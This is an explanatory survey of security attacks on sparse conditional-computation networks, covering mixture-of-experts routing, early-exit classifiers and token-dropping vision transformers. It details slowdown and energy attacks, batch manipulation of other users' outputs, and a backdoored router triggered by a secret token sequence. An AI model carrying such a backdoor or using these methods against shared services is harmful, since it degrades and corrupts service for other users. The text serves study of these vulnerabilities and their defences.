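# Security vulnerabilities of sparse conditional computation in neural networks

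## How a network chooses which of its parts to run

Conditional computation means running only some parts of a neural network for each input and letting the input determine which ones. The best-known example is the mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which sends each token (a word or a piece of a word) through a few of its many subnetworks. Other networks stop early on easy inputs, skip layers, or discard parts of an image that seem unimportant. Engineers adopted these designs to save computation, but they give attackers opportunities that a conventional network would not. Because the input determines what the hardware does, someone who can shape an input can influence which computations run, and someone who can observe the hardware can infer things about the input. In experiments, researchers have used these weaknesses to change other users' answers, slow down shared servers, and recover private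 prompts.

A conventional, or dense, network uses all of its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) on every token, so doubling the parameters roughly doubles the arithmetic. Conditional computation uses only some of the parameters on each token, so a network can grow without a proportional increase in arithmetic. Mistral Large 4 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its parameters. Mistral (2026), the French company that built it, lists 1.05 trillion parameters in total, of which 52 billion, or about 5%, are active, meaning that they take part in processing a single token. Mistral's preview page of 6 October 2026 gave 49 billion active parameters. The difference seems to come from what is counted, since Maier (2026) explains in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, a blog post about the model, that the higher figure includes the embedding and output layers, which turn tokens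 into vectors and vectors back into tokens. Each token goes through 4 of 128 experts, plus one shared expert that every token uses.

Running only part of the network reduces arithmetic but not memory use. All trillion parameters must remain available because the network may use any of them for the next token. According to *Mistral Large 4*, a news.at report on the release, every example in the model's documentation runs it on eight GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation.

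Not all MoE models are this sparse. Mixtral-8×7B, an earlier Mistral model that security researchers have used heavily, has eight experts per layer and 12.9 billion active parameters out of 46.7 billion, according to *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024). Both designs are widely used. *RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the configuration files of 139 MoE models with more than 1,000 downloads each on Hugging Face, the main public repository of models. Over half had eight or fewer experts per layer, like Mixtral. The rest had 128 to 512 and typically ran 2 to 12 of them for each token.

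### One token through a mixture-of-experts layer

Most large language models are transformers: stacks of blocks, each with an attention layer, where tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward layer, which processes every token separately. In an MoE model, n parallel feed-forward networks, the experts, take the place of the single one, and a small learned function, the router (or gate), sits in front of them. By the time a token arrives there it is a vector z, a long list of numbers. The router computes a score for each expert from z. Under top-k routing only the k experts with the highest scores run, and the layer's output is their weighted sum:

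y = Σ g_i(z) e_i(z), over the k chosen experts

Here e_i(z) is the output of expert i, and g_i(z) is the weight that the router's score gives it.

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the router's scores for one token are 1.0, −1.0, 2.0 and 0.5. Experts 3 and 1 score highest, so experts 2 and 4 never run. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, turns the two remaining scores into weights that add up to one: e^2.0 is about 7.39 and e^1.0 about 2.72, which gives 0.73 for expert 3 and 0.27 for expert 1. Let the vectors have just two entries, and let expert 3 return (4, 0) and expert 1 return (0, 2). Then

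y = 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (2.92, 0.54)

The block adds y to the original z and passes the sum on. The path that carries z around the layer unchanged is a residual connection, and it will matter shortly. (Designs differ in a detail here. In the version that Huang and colleagues write down, the softmax runs over all four scores, and the weights would be 0.61 and 0.22.)

Two features of this calculation recur in the attacks. First, top-k routing runs exactly k experts for every token, so the amount of expert work is fixed and the input determines only which experts run. Second, the selection changes abruptly. A small change to z usually shifts the weights a little, but if it raises expert 4's score just above expert 1's, a subnetwork with entirely different parameters supplies about a quarter of the output. Mixtral has 32 such layers, each with its own router, so a changed selection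 in an early layer alters the vector that every later router scores.

### Expert capacity and dropped tokens

A server rarely handles one request at a time. It groups requests, often from different users, into a batch, because GPUs work most efficiently on large blocks of data. A batch of B sequences with T tokens each holds BT tokens, and top-k routing produces kBT assignments of tokens to experts. An even spread would give each of the n experts kBT/n of them. Routing is seldom that even, and some implementations therefore reserve a buffer of fixed size for each expert, its capacity:

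B_e = round(kCBT / n)

When the factor C is 1, every expert has room for exactly its average share of assignments, up to rounding. A larger C leaves room for some imbalance, while a C below 1 means that some assignments must fail. In the four-expert layer above, two sequences of eight tokens produce 32 assignments, so each expert has 8 places when C = 1 and 10 when C = 1.25.

Each token goes to k different experts, so an expert can receive at most BT tokens, and overflow becomes impossible once C reaches n/k. This threshold is 2 in the small example. With 128 experts and k = 4 it would be 32, so every expert would need a buffer 32 times the average load, and most of that space would usually be empty. Hayes and colleagues give this wasted computation and memory as the reason for setting limits.

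When an expert's buffer is full, the implementation either sends the extra token to another expert with room or drops it. A dropped token stays in the text, but the full expert contributes nothing to y. With k = 2, the token's other expert may still process it. If it is dropped from both, y is zero and the residual connection carries z unchanged to the next layer, so the token still influences everything downstream.

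Which tokens miss their chosen experts depends on their order in the batch. In what Hayes and colleagues call vanilla routing, the implementation goes through the batch from first token to last, assigning each token to its top-choice expert, and then repeats the process for second choices. Earlier tokens, possibly from another user, can therefore fill an expert's buffer before later tokens are assigned. Without a buffer limit, the experts that process a token would depend only on that token's own vector. Expert-choice routing, in which each expert takes its highest-scoring tokens from the batch, also makes one user's result depend on another's input.

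Mixtral's default implementation doesn't limit how many tokens an expert can accept, though Hayes and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers trained and deployed many MoE transformers with finite buffers. Current serving software appears to favor having no limit. Huang and colleagues write that inference engines such as vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, run all the experts on a GPU in one joint operation, which takes longer as the total load grows. If so, an overloaded expert doesn't drop tokens, but it makes other users in the batch wait where they might otherwise have received a wrong answer.

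### Balance in training and imbalance at inference

Routers left to themselves tend to favour a few experts, since the experts that receive tokens improve and so attract more. Developers counter this with an extra term in the training objective. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger the Straggler*, give its usual form, the load-balancing loss:

L = N_e Σ f_e P_e, over all experts

N_e is the number of experts, written n in the formulas above. For each expert e, f_e is the fraction of a training batch's tokens that go to it, and P_e is the probability that the router's softmax assigns to it, averaged over the batch. With four experts, one expert per token and a perfectly even spread, every f_e and P_e equals 1/4, so L = 4 × 4 × 1/16 = 1. If all tokens go to one expert with full probability, L rises to 4. Because f_e comes from counting tokens, it has no useful gradient, the slope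 that training follows to reduce L. Training therefore balances the load through P_e, lowering an expert's probability more strongly the more tokens it already receives.

The loss applies only during training. Zhang and colleagues point out that a production system typically loads a fixed router and does not impose the constraint again. Only a tendency learned from ordinary text remains in the router's weights, and Huang and colleagues found that inputs unlike the training data can break it.

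The guarantee has another gap because L measures averages over a batch. A router could reach the ideal value while sending all the tokens of one document to a single expert, as long as the other documents in the batch went to other experts. An attacker who finds such a document can send many copies of it without the others.

### Experts on different GPUs

A model with a trillion parameters needs many GPUs, and operators commonly divide it using expert parallelism, which places different experts on different GPUs. The simplest arrangement assigns experts in order, so with eight experts and four GPUs, experts 0 and 1 go on GPU 0, experts 2 and 3 go on GPU 1, and so on. At each MoE layer, the system sends every token's vector to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, those GPUs run the experts, and a second exchange returns the results. The GPUs synchronise at this second exchange, so the layer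 takes as long as its most heavily loaded GPU, called the straggler, while GPUs that finish earlier sit idle.

With k = 2, a thousand tokens make 2,000 assignments, or 500 on each of the four GPUs if the load is even. If every token picks experts 0 and 1, GPU 0 has all 2,000 and the other three have none. The total work is the same, but the expert part of the layer takes about four times as long. If every token picks experts 0 and 2 instead, the load splits between two GPUs and the time only doubles. The slowdown therefore depends on which GPU holds each expert, which a customer normally cannot see. These ratios apply only to the time spent running experts. Attention also takes time, so the delay of a whole request should grow by less.

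Such delays matter most in prefill, the phase in which the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and arithmetic speed is the bottleneck. Decoding, the next phase, produces the answer one token at a time and depends more on how fast the GPU can read its memory. Prefill largely determines the time to first token (TTFT), the delay between a request's arrival and the first token of the answer. Providers make contractual promises about TTFT, and Huang and colleagues cite a common target for chatbots of under 20 seconds for 99% of requests. Experts can be spread over many devices during prefill. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 32 for its DeepSeek-V3 model.

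DeepSeek has published a load balancer that operators can use to move experts between GPUs based on observed use. It changes which GPU holds each expert, but not which experts the router chooses. Because moving experts adds overhead, the balancer acts only at intervals, for which Huang and colleagues give ten minutes as an example, so a burst of hostile requests can begin and end between two adjustments.

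### Early exits, skipped layers and dropped image tokens

An early-exit network has small classifiers at several intermediate layers and returns the first answer that passes a confidence test. It may need only a few layers for an easy photograph but all of them for a hard one.

Layer-skipping networks have a single exit at the end. A small gate before each layer, or group of layers, determines from the input whether that layer or group runs. If it is skipped, the residual connection carries the data past it.

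Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Some of these models score the tokens during processing and drop the ones that seem unimportant, so a bird against an empty sky takes less computation than a crowded street. This is also called "token dropping", but it depends on the image's content and can happen even when no expert's buffer is full.

In all these designs the input affects how much computation the network does, whereas top-k routing keeps that amount fixed. At worst, an attacker can make an early-exit network run every layer, or a vision transformer keep every token. This takes as much computation as the ordinary network, plus a little for the tests for exiting or dropping tokens. An operator who bought hardware for the average case may still run out of capacity long before that point.

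### What attackers want and where they stand

Some attackers want wrong outputs, for themselves or for someone else. Others want to make a service slower or more expensive, and still others want private data, such as the text of another user's prompt. What they can achieve depends mostly on their position.

An attacker with black-box access can send inputs to a model but knows nothing about the system behind the interface. Anyone with an account has this access, and Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who has nothing more and does not care about the quality of the answer. An attacker with white-box access also knows the weights and internal values, and can use them to calculate in advance how the routers will direct a prompt. Anyone can get white-box access to an open model, such as Large 4, whose weights Mistral released in late October 2026.

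An attacker needs some luck or some control over scheduling to share a batch with a victim. In Hayes and colleagues' experiment, the attacker only submits text, but controls every sequence in the batch except the victim's, as well as the order, so the victim's sequence always comes last. A customer of a busy public service could not count on nearly that much control, and Hayes and colleagues concede that an attacker could not realistically ensure such grouping every time.

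An attacker can also observe the hardware, either from another program on the same machine or by controlling the machine itself, and may not need to send the network any input. Which experts ran can affect timing and memory use, and a leak of this kind is called a side channel. Because the choice of experts depends on the tokens, an attacker who learns which experts ran also learns something about the text.

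An attacker who supplies the weights is in one respect the most powerful, because they can build a weakness instead of looking for one. In Zhang and colleagues' work, a malicious publisher takes a clean model, changes only its router, and uploads the result to a public repository. The altered router behaves almost normally until a prompt contains a secret sequence of tokens, called a backdoor trigger. The publisher needs only an ordinary account to send the trigger. However, the publisher must also know on which GPU the operator will place each expert, which is a demanding condition, and Zhang and colleagues exclude systems that move experts around.

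An older and better-known way to run up a language model's costs is to make its output longer. Attackers have built prompts that keep a model generating until it reaches its length limit, or that keep a reasoning model from finishing its reasoning. These attacks work equally well on dense models, and a service that charges by the token bills the attacker for the extra output. At Mistral's listed price of $2.10 per million output tokens, a forced answer of 100,000 tokens costs 21 cents. Slowdown attacks on conditional computation instead increase the work or waiting time per token. A provider that bills by length charges the same for a prompt that overloads one GPU as for a harmless prompt of equal length. Capping the length of answers does not help, because the delay occurs in prefill, before the answer begins.

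## Inputs that stop early-exit networks from exiting early

An attacker can make an early-exit network run in full by altering an image so that it fails every confidence test. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, found that changes too small for a person to notice are enough. They named the attack DeepSloth and tried it on two designs of image classifier. Shallow-Deep Networks add a small classifier to every block of an existing network. The networks tested were VGG-16 and MobileNet, with 14 exits each, and ResNet-56, with 27. The second design, MSDNet, was built around early exits from the start and has six.

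### The exit rule and the loss

Each exit gives a probability for every class. The Shallow-Deep Networks stop at the first exit where the highest probability reaches a threshold. MSDNet stops when the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, is low enough. Hong and colleagues chose thresholds that save as much computation as possible while losing at most 5% of the model's best accuracy. They also tried a limit of 15%, but the figures below are for the 5% limit.

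Suppose an exit has two classes and a confidence threshold of 0.8. For a photograph of a cat, it gives 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", so the network stops there. An ordinary adversarial attack, which tries to cause a wrong answer, might change these scores to 0.05 and 0.95, but the network would still stop at the same exit. To keep it running, the attacker must hold both scores below 0.8, for example near 0.5, at every exit, because the network stops at the first confident one.

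DeepSloth therefore looks for a change v to the image x that minimises

L(v) = Σ CE(F_i(x + v), u), over all exits before the last

F_i is the prediction at exit i, u is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the prediction equals u. In the cat example it is 1.20 for the original prediction and 0.69 for an even split. The attack takes 30 steps. In each one it moves every pixel value by 0.002 in whichever direction lowers L, then trims the total change to at most 0.03 per value. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is about 8 of 255 levels. (The update rule as printed adds the gradient, which would push the predictions away from uniform. The method as described needs a minus sign.)

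### Measuring the lost savings

To measure early exiting in networks with different numbers of exits, Hong and colleagues plot the share of images that have exited early against the share of the full computation used so far. They call the area under this curve the efficacy. It is close to 1 if nearly all images exit almost immediately and 0 if none exits early.

Take a network with exits after 25%, 50% and 75% of its computation. Of 100 images, 40 leave at the first exit, 30 at the second and 20 at the third, while 10 go to the end. The curve rises from 0 to 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 and then stays flat. Adding up the four strips under it gives

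0.25 × (0.2 + 0.55 + 0.8 + 0.9) = 0.61

Now suppose that under attack only 10 images leave early, all at the third exit. The same sum gives an efficacy of 0.04, a fall of 94%. The average computation per image rises from 50% to 97.5% of the full network's, so the network does slightly less than twice the work. A near-total loss of efficacy means that nearly all the savings are gone, and the slowdown depends on how large those savings were.

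The attacker in the main experiment had white-box access and made a separate perturbation for each image. The test sets were CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, and the harder Tiny ImageNet. Each table cell gives the values before and after the attack.

| Network | CIFAR-10 efficacy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Tiny ImageNet efficacy | Tiny ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | 0.89 → 0.06 | 85% → 17% | 0.64 → 0.06 | 55% → 7% |
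| VGG-16 | 0.77 → 0.01 | 88% → 13% | 0.39 → 0.00 | 57% → 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.83 → 0.01 | 87% → 12% | 0.42 → 0.02 | 57% → 6% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.52 → 0.00 | 87% → 19% | 0.25 → 0.00 | 51% → 7% |

Efficacy fell by more than 90% in every case. If efficacy roughly measures the share of computation saved, VGG-16 used about four times its usual computation on CIFAR-10 but only about 1.6 times on Tiny ImageNet, where it normally saved less.

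The attack also lowered accuracy, because its loss does not use the correct label. An attacker who wants to increase computation without causing noticeable errors can tilt the target distribution slightly towards the correct class. On CIFAR-10, this version left VGG-16 with 81% accuracy and an efficacy of 0.02. The type of perturbation limit affected efficacy more. When Hong and colleagues limited the combined size of the changes across the whole image, instead of the change to each pixel value, VGG-16 kept an efficacy of 0.12 or 0.22, depending on how they measured size.

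Ordinary attacks mostly sped the network up. One version of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for causing misclassification, targets the average over all exits. It cut ResNet-56's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87% to 1%. Efficacy rose from 0.52 to 0.82 because the exits became confident in wrong answers. Basic PGD on VGG-16 may be an exception. One of the paper's tables shows efficacy falling from 0.77 to 0.55, but another lists 0.79 for what seems to be the same test.

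### A network split between a device and the cloud

Computing a perturbation takes several forward and backward passes through the network, so the attacker does more arithmetic than the attack adds for the victim. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for a setting where a failed exit harms the victim more than extra arithmetic would. They split MSDNet at its first exit, with the first part on a small device and the rest in the cloud, so that the device sends the cloud only the images that fail to exit early.

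Normally, 5% of CIFAR-10 images and 67% of Tiny ImageNet images needed processing on the server. A round trip to a nearby Amazon server took about 11 milliseconds, so the average delay per image was about 0.5 milliseconds for CIFAR-10 and 7.4 milliseconds for Tiny ImageNet. DeepSloth raised the shares to 96% and 99.97%, which increased the average delay to about 11 milliseconds on both datasets, about what it would be without splitting the network.

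The paper's abstract says the attack amplifies latency by 1.5 to 5 times, which reads like a comparison of the victim's delay before and after the attack. The experiment instead divides the delay added to the victim by the time the attacker spends, about 2 milliseconds per image on a Tesla V100 GPU. With rounded figures, this gives (11 − 0.5) / 2, or about 5, for CIFAR-10 and (11 − 7.4) / 2, or about 2, for Tiny ImageNet. Dividing the victim's delay after the attack by its delay before would give 22 and 1.5. The published ratio matters to an attacker who wants to spend less time than the victim loses, but it changes with the attacker's hardware.

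The scenario also requires an attacker who can alter the images before they reach the network, for example by taking over the camera. Invisible changes are useful to this attacker because the images belong to someone else. A customer who chooses their own inputs doesn't need to hide any changes and could submit images that are already hard for the network.

### Attacks without the victim's weights

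The attacker can avoid most of the computation by making one perturbation and adding it to every image. This universal perturbation took about 2 seconds to compute but worked much less well, lowering efficacy by 3 to 21%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.62 and MSDNet's only from 0.89 to 0.85. A perturbation made for a single class worked better, lowering VGG-16's efficacy to 0.47 on average. Random noise of the same size lowered efficacy by at most 3%, so even the universal perturbation exploited something specific to the networks.

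An attacker without the victim's weights can also train a substitute model and try images made for it on the victim. Images made for a VGG-16 substitute trained on 10% of the victim's training data lowered a VGG-16 victim's efficacy on CIFAR-10 from 0.77 to 0.66, and training the substitute on half the data lowered it to 0.45. A substitute trained on a related dataset, CIFAR-100, brought it to 0.63. Images made for MSDNet also lowered VGG-16's efficacy to 0.63, but images made for VGG-16 barely affected MSDNet. These attackers still needed a good guess about the victim's data or design, and they achieved only part of the white-box effect.

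DeepSloth images made for MSDNet also affected SkipNet, a network that skips layers but has no early exits. SkipNet's average computational saving over an equivalent full network fell from about 50% to 32%, and its accuracy fell from about 94% to 37%.

### Skipped layers and inactive neurons

Haque and colleagues (2020), in *ILFO*, attacked layer-skipping networks directly. A gate either runs a block or skips it, so its decision gives an attacker little gradient to follow. ILFO instead uses the network's intermediate outputs as a proxy for the energy that an input will use. According to the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), the attack tries to activate every block, and its loss penalizes large perturbations so that the image still looks normal. The attack restored up to 100% of the arithmetic that skipping had saved. Restoring all of it would double the work of a network that normally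 skips half its computation.

Other networks save computation by activating only some of the neurons or channels in a layer. *GradAuto*, by Pan, Zheng and colleagues, presents a single method for attacking both these networks and networks that skip layers.

Energy attacks are also called sponge attacks, after the sponge examples that Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2020. Sponge examples exploit the hardware or the way software splits text into tokens, so they can work against ordinary networks too. For instance, some accelerators skip multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros inside the network uses more energy. *Energy-Latency Attacks* points out that an attacker gains little if the network already produces few zeros. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds that the usual GPU software generally does not skip zeros. DeepSloth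 and ILFO do not depend on such hardware, because the early exits and gates they attack remove whole blocks of computation on any machine.

### Early exits in language models

Text is harder to perturb than an image because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. In 2023, two groups found ways around this for BERT and related language models, which developers adapt to tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Both groups used GLUE, a collection of sentence-classification tasks.

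The models use different exit rules. DeeBERT stops when entropy is low enough. PABEE stops when a set number of consecutive exits (the patience) agree. PastFuture combines the predictions made so far with estimates of what later exits would predict.

*Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents SAME, an attack designed to work against the first two rules. One part of its loss pushes every exit towards a uniform prediction, as in DeepSloth. The other part sets a target label for each exit so that neighbouring exits disagree, which keeps resetting PABEE's count. The attack also gives more weight to the layers after the current exit, since it still has to make the network use them. It changes at most 10% of the words, either by replacing them or by adding what look like typing errors. In one film review, changing "but" to "bujt" kept the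 early layers from detecting the contrast in the sentence.

On average, SAME removed about 80% of the efficiency gain. On film reviews, DeeBERT normally used about 5 of its 12 layers, but it used about 11 under the word-replacing version of the attack. With RoBERTa as the underlying model, it used only about 7 or 8 layers on the same task under attack. RoBERTa's developers had trained it for longer and on more text than BERT.

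*BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023) introduces WAFFLE, an attack that adapts existing programs that swap words for synonyms to cause misclassification. WAFFLE instead scores each candidate sentence by how close the predictions at all exits are to uniform, and keeps swapping words until the score is high enough. Changing "He" to "Her" in one sentence made it pass all 11 early exits. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the attack reduced PABEE's efficacy from 0.28 to 0.05 and PastFuture's from 0.50 to 0.05.

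Coalson and colleagues conclude that more complex exit rules are more vulnerable, but their results are weak evidence for this. PastFuture lost the most efficacy and DeeBERT the least, but PastFuture also had the most efficacy before the attack. The proportional losses were closer: on the four tasks where they tested all three, the stronger version of WAFFLE removed on average about 63% of DeeBERT's efficacy, 68% of PABEE's and 69% of PastFuture's. DeeBERT also ran on a different underlying model from the other two.

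Mismatched subjects and verbs and changed names seem to make a text hard for early-exit models. In a sample of 100 sentences that WAFFLE altered to slow a model successfully, 84 had a subject and verb that did not match and 31 had a changed name. The number of changed words did not affect the slowdown. Ordinary attacks introduced similar errors without slowing the model much. Coalson and colleagues think this is because those attacks make the model confident in a wrong answer, while WAFFLE makes it unsure of every answer.

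Chen and colleagues also found that ordinary attacks do little to slow the models. One such attack, HotFlip, made a RoBERTa model with entropy-based exits faster on a duplicate-question task, raising its speedup over the full model from 2.09 to 6.48 times. PastFuture is a partial exception, because TextFooler, an ordinary word-swapping attack, cut PastFuture's efficacy from 0.50 to 0.19 on a question-answering task, though WAFFLE cut it further, to 0.07. An operator who uses PastFuture may therefore see some slowdown from attackers who only want wrong answers.

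SAME needs white-box access, but its sentences had some effect on other models, removing between 10% and 55% of the victim's efficiency gain, depending on the pair of models and the task. Coalson and colleagues found that the underlying model affected transfer more than the exit rule did. On the RTE task, sentences made for PABEE on BERT lowered PastFuture's efficacy on BERT from 0.50 to 0.29, but lowered PABEE's efficacy on ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, only from 0.22 to 0.21.

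A universal trigger is a word meant to slow the model when placed in front of any sentence. Of 1,000 random words tried on a tenth of the film reviews, the best was "unable", which lowered efficacy by 9% and accuracy by 14% over the whole test set. Repeating it three times lowered efficacy by 18%. Finding a trigger this way needs no training data, but the attacker must be able to see how long each answer takes. The trigger also slows the model much less than a sentence made for that purpose.

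### Why the usual defences fall short

The standard defence against adversarial inputs is adversarial training, which adds such inputs to the training data with their correct labels. Hong and colleagues trained VGG-16 this way on CIFAR-10 with PGD images. Under DeepSloth, the network's accuracy was 70%, close to its 72% on clean images, but its efficacy fell from 0.61 to 0.33 because confidence at the early exits was still often too low to stop the computation. An efficacy of 0.33 is much better than the undefended network's 0.01, but the defence also reduced accuracy on clean images from 89% to 72% and efficacy from 0.77 to 0.61.

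Training the exits on DeepSloth images instead kept efficacy at 0.74 on clean images and 0.44 under attack. But this network was weak against ordinary attacks. PGD targeting all exits cut its accuracy to 14%, compared with 35% for a network trained against that version of PGD. When the exits were trained on both kinds of image, efficacy fell back to 0.61 on clean images and 0.33 under DeepSloth, so the benefit of the slowdown training disappeared.

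The results for text conflict. Chen and colleagues retrained models on an equal mix of clean and adversarial sentences, then adjusted the thresholds so that the average speedup on clean text matched the original 2.25 times. Without the defence, the SAME attack cut the speedup to 1.18 times. Training on TextFooler's sentences raised the speedup under attack to 1.58 times, and training on SAME's sentences raised it to 1.78 when averaged across their four test cases. One PABEE model recovered almost completely, from 1.32 to 3.20 times, compared with 3.45 on clean text. The comparison lists speedups but not accuracies, so it does not show whether adjusting the thresholds made the answers worse.

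Coalson and colleagues measured accuracy and found that adversarial training gave a poor trade-off between speed and accuracy. With its usual patience of 6, adversarially trained PABEE had an efficacy of only 0.04 on clean text. It hardly ever exited early, so an attacker could not slow it further. When they reduced the patience to 2 to encourage exits, one model reached an efficacy of 0.65, but its accuracy on RTE, which has two possible answers, was 53%, little better than guessing.

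Cleaning up the input worked better. Coalson and colleagues gave ChatGPT 50 WAFFLE sentences from each of two tasks and asked it to fix them. On MNLI, the average exit moved from layer 11.5 to 7.5 and accuracy rose from 54% to 66%. On the duplicate-questions task, the average exit moved from layer 9.6 to 7.1 and accuracy rose from 56% to 80%. Grammarly, a grammar checker, hardly changed either measure. The samples were small, and nobody had designed the attack to survive a rewrite. Coalson and colleagues also acknowledge that the cleaning takes longer than the early-exit model's average running time. Passing every input through a large language model to protect the savings of a small classifier makes no economic sense, but a service that already filters its inputs for other reasons might get the benefit at little extra cost.

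Hong and colleagues suggest monitoring for users whose inputs continue past the early exits more often than normal. This adds little work, since the server already has the exit point of each input. It would probably catch an attacker who sends many altered images from one account, but it would also flag a customer whose legitimate inputs are unusually difficult.

### From classifiers to generated text

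All these experiments used classifiers that are small by current standards. BERT has 110 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth of Mistral Large 4's total. A classifier also gives one answer per input, so an attacker can force at most one full run of the network per input. Chen and colleagues point out that when a model generates text with early exits, an attacker can increase both the number of layers used per token and the number of tokens. If such a model normally uses half its layers, an input that forces full depth and doubles the length of the answer would take roughly four times the computation.

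By 2026 researchers were treating early exits as one case of a larger problem. Gu and colleagues group them with vision transformers that drop tokens and with MoE routing. They note that an attacker can also target all of these by poisoning the training data, and that response times can be a side channel. They object to judging an attack only by how much extra computation it causes, because the same increase may be harmless on a server with spare capacity and serious in a car that has to react within a fixed time. Operators can cap the computation per input, but an early-exit network already has a cap, its full depth. A lower cap would force the network to answer from an exit that has just failed its confidence test.

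## Images that make a vision transformer keep every token

As with early-exit networks, an attacker can alter an image to make a vision transformer that drops tokens skip almost no computation. Most experiments used ViT-Small or DeiT-Small, two image classifiers with the same architecture. Each cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches and adds a classification token, whose final vector determines the answer. Passing all 197 tokens through the 12 transformer blocks takes about 4.6 billion arithmetic operations, or 4.6 GFLOPs. Researchers have attacked A-ViT, ATS and AdaViT, three methods of reducing this number.

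### How the model chooses what to drop

A-ViT gives every token a halting score between 0 and 1 in each block and adds up the scores from block to block. When a token's total reaches a threshold just below 1, the model drops it for all the remaining blocks. Suppose the threshold is 0.99. A patch of empty sky that scores 0.5 per block lasts for two blocks, while a patch showing a bird's head that scores 0.1 lasts for ten. The score comes from the first number in the token's vector, so computing it costs next to nothing. (The developers first published A-ViT under the title *AdaViT* (2021), which is confusingly also the name of the different method below.)

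ATS, introduced in *Adaptive Token Sampling For Efficient Vision Transformers* (2021), scores a token mainly by how strongly the classification token attends to it. The model scales the scores to add up to 1, lays them end to end as segments of a line from 0 to 1, and places evenly spaced points along the line. It keeps each token whose segment contains at least one point. For example, if four tokens have scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the points are at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, three points fall on token 1 and one on token 3, so the model keeps two tokens. If all four scores were equal, each point would fall on a different token and the model would keep them all.

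AdaViT adds a small decision network to each block from the second onwards. This network selects which tokens to keep and which attention heads (parallel parts of the attention layer) to run, and it can skip the block's whole attention layer or feed-forward layer.

All these scores and decisions depend on the image, so the saving does too. *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) explains that large uniform areas let many A-ViT tokens halt early, while clutter keeps them active for longer. ATS saves the most when the classification token attends to only a few patches.

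### A separate perturbation for each image

Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), in *DeSparsify*, attacked all three methods with white-box access. They changed each pixel value by at most 16 of 255 levels, twice the limit in the DeepSloth experiments. The attack minimises

L = L_atk + λ L_cls

L_atk differs for each method. For A-ViT, it pushes the running totals of the halting scores towards zero. If the sky patch's score falls from 0.5 to 0.05 per block, its total after 12 blocks is only 0.6, so the model never drops it. For ATS, L_atk measures how far the token scores in each block are from equal. For AdaViT, it pushes every decision towards "keep".

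L_cls preserves the original prediction by penalising differences between the model's outputs for the altered and unaltered images. An operator who monitors only the answers is therefore less likely to notice the attack. A small weight, λ = 0.0008, preserved nearly all the accuracy and changed the amount of computation by about 1%.

The table shows the average computation of DeiT-Small on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with its own perturbation. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less.

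| Method | Normal GFLOPs | GFLOPs under attack | Increase | Share of saving removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATS | 3.09 | 4.20 | 36% | 74% |
| AdaViT | 2.25 | 3.27 | 45% | 44% |
| A-ViT | 3.57 | 4.60 | 29% | 100% |

ATS normally saves 4.60 − 3.09 = 1.51 GFLOPs per image. The attack adds back 4.20 − 3.09 = 1.11 GFLOPs, which is 74% of the saving but 36% of the normal computation. Across the models tested, the attack increases GFLOPs by 29 to 45%. Yehezkel and colleagues report increases of 74%, 44% and 100%, but their table shows that these are shares of the saving. A-ViT has the smallest increase, even though it loses its entire saving, because it saved the least to begin with.

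No image can raise the computation much above the ordinary model's 4.6 GFLOPs, so the largest possible increase is about 49% for ATS, 29% for A-ViT and 104% for AdaViT. AdaViT probably cannot reach 104%, because it used no tokens in blocks 4, 10 and 12 on unaltered images, and the attack could not make it use any there.

Images that normally need little computation were easier to attack. With ATS, the attack raised computation from an average of 2.7 GFLOPs to 4.2 for these images, but only from 3.3 to 3.9 for images that normally need more.

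Computing a perturbation took 11 to 22 seconds per image, depending on the method. For ATS it took 15 seconds, and the altered image added about one millisecond to the victim's processing time. An attacker could justify the computation by sending the same image many times, or by making one perturbation for many images. A perturbation trained on 1,000 images of one class removed 21% of the saving for ATS, 30% for AdaViT and 49% for A-ViT on new images of that class. A universal perturbation, trained on images from many classes, took 12 to 17 minutes to compute and removed 14%, 19% and 25% of the saving, respectively. These reusable perturbations also lowered accuracy by roughly 4 to 13 percentage points.

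Perturbations made for one method mostly failed against the others, so an attacker using them has to know which method the victim uses. Training each image's perturbation against all three methods at once largely solved this problem. The resulting perturbations removed 50% of the saving for ATS, 38% for AdaViT and 93% for A-ViT.

### What the hardware measurements show

Yehezkel and colleagues report hardware effects only for ATS. The AdaViT and A-ViT code they tested sets dropped tokens to zero but still processes them, so the GFLOPs for these two methods reflect a saving that the code did not achieve. On an RTX 3090 GPU running ATS, the attack raised the energy per image by 72%, from 2,663 to 4,595 millijoules. The time per image, which the paper calls throughput, rose by 8%, from 12.8 to 13.8 milliseconds.

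The ordinary model without ATS took 10.9 milliseconds and 3,020 millijoules. ATS made the model slower on this GPU even without an attack, because the sampling has its own overhead. It is harder to explain why ATS under attack used 52% more energy than the ordinary model while doing less arithmetic. A stronger attack in the appendix, with changes of up to 32 levels, raised the computation to 4.42 GFLOPs but the energy to only 3,339 millijoules, an increase of 25%. The energy measurements seem too noisy to support the 72% figure.

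### One visible patch for every image

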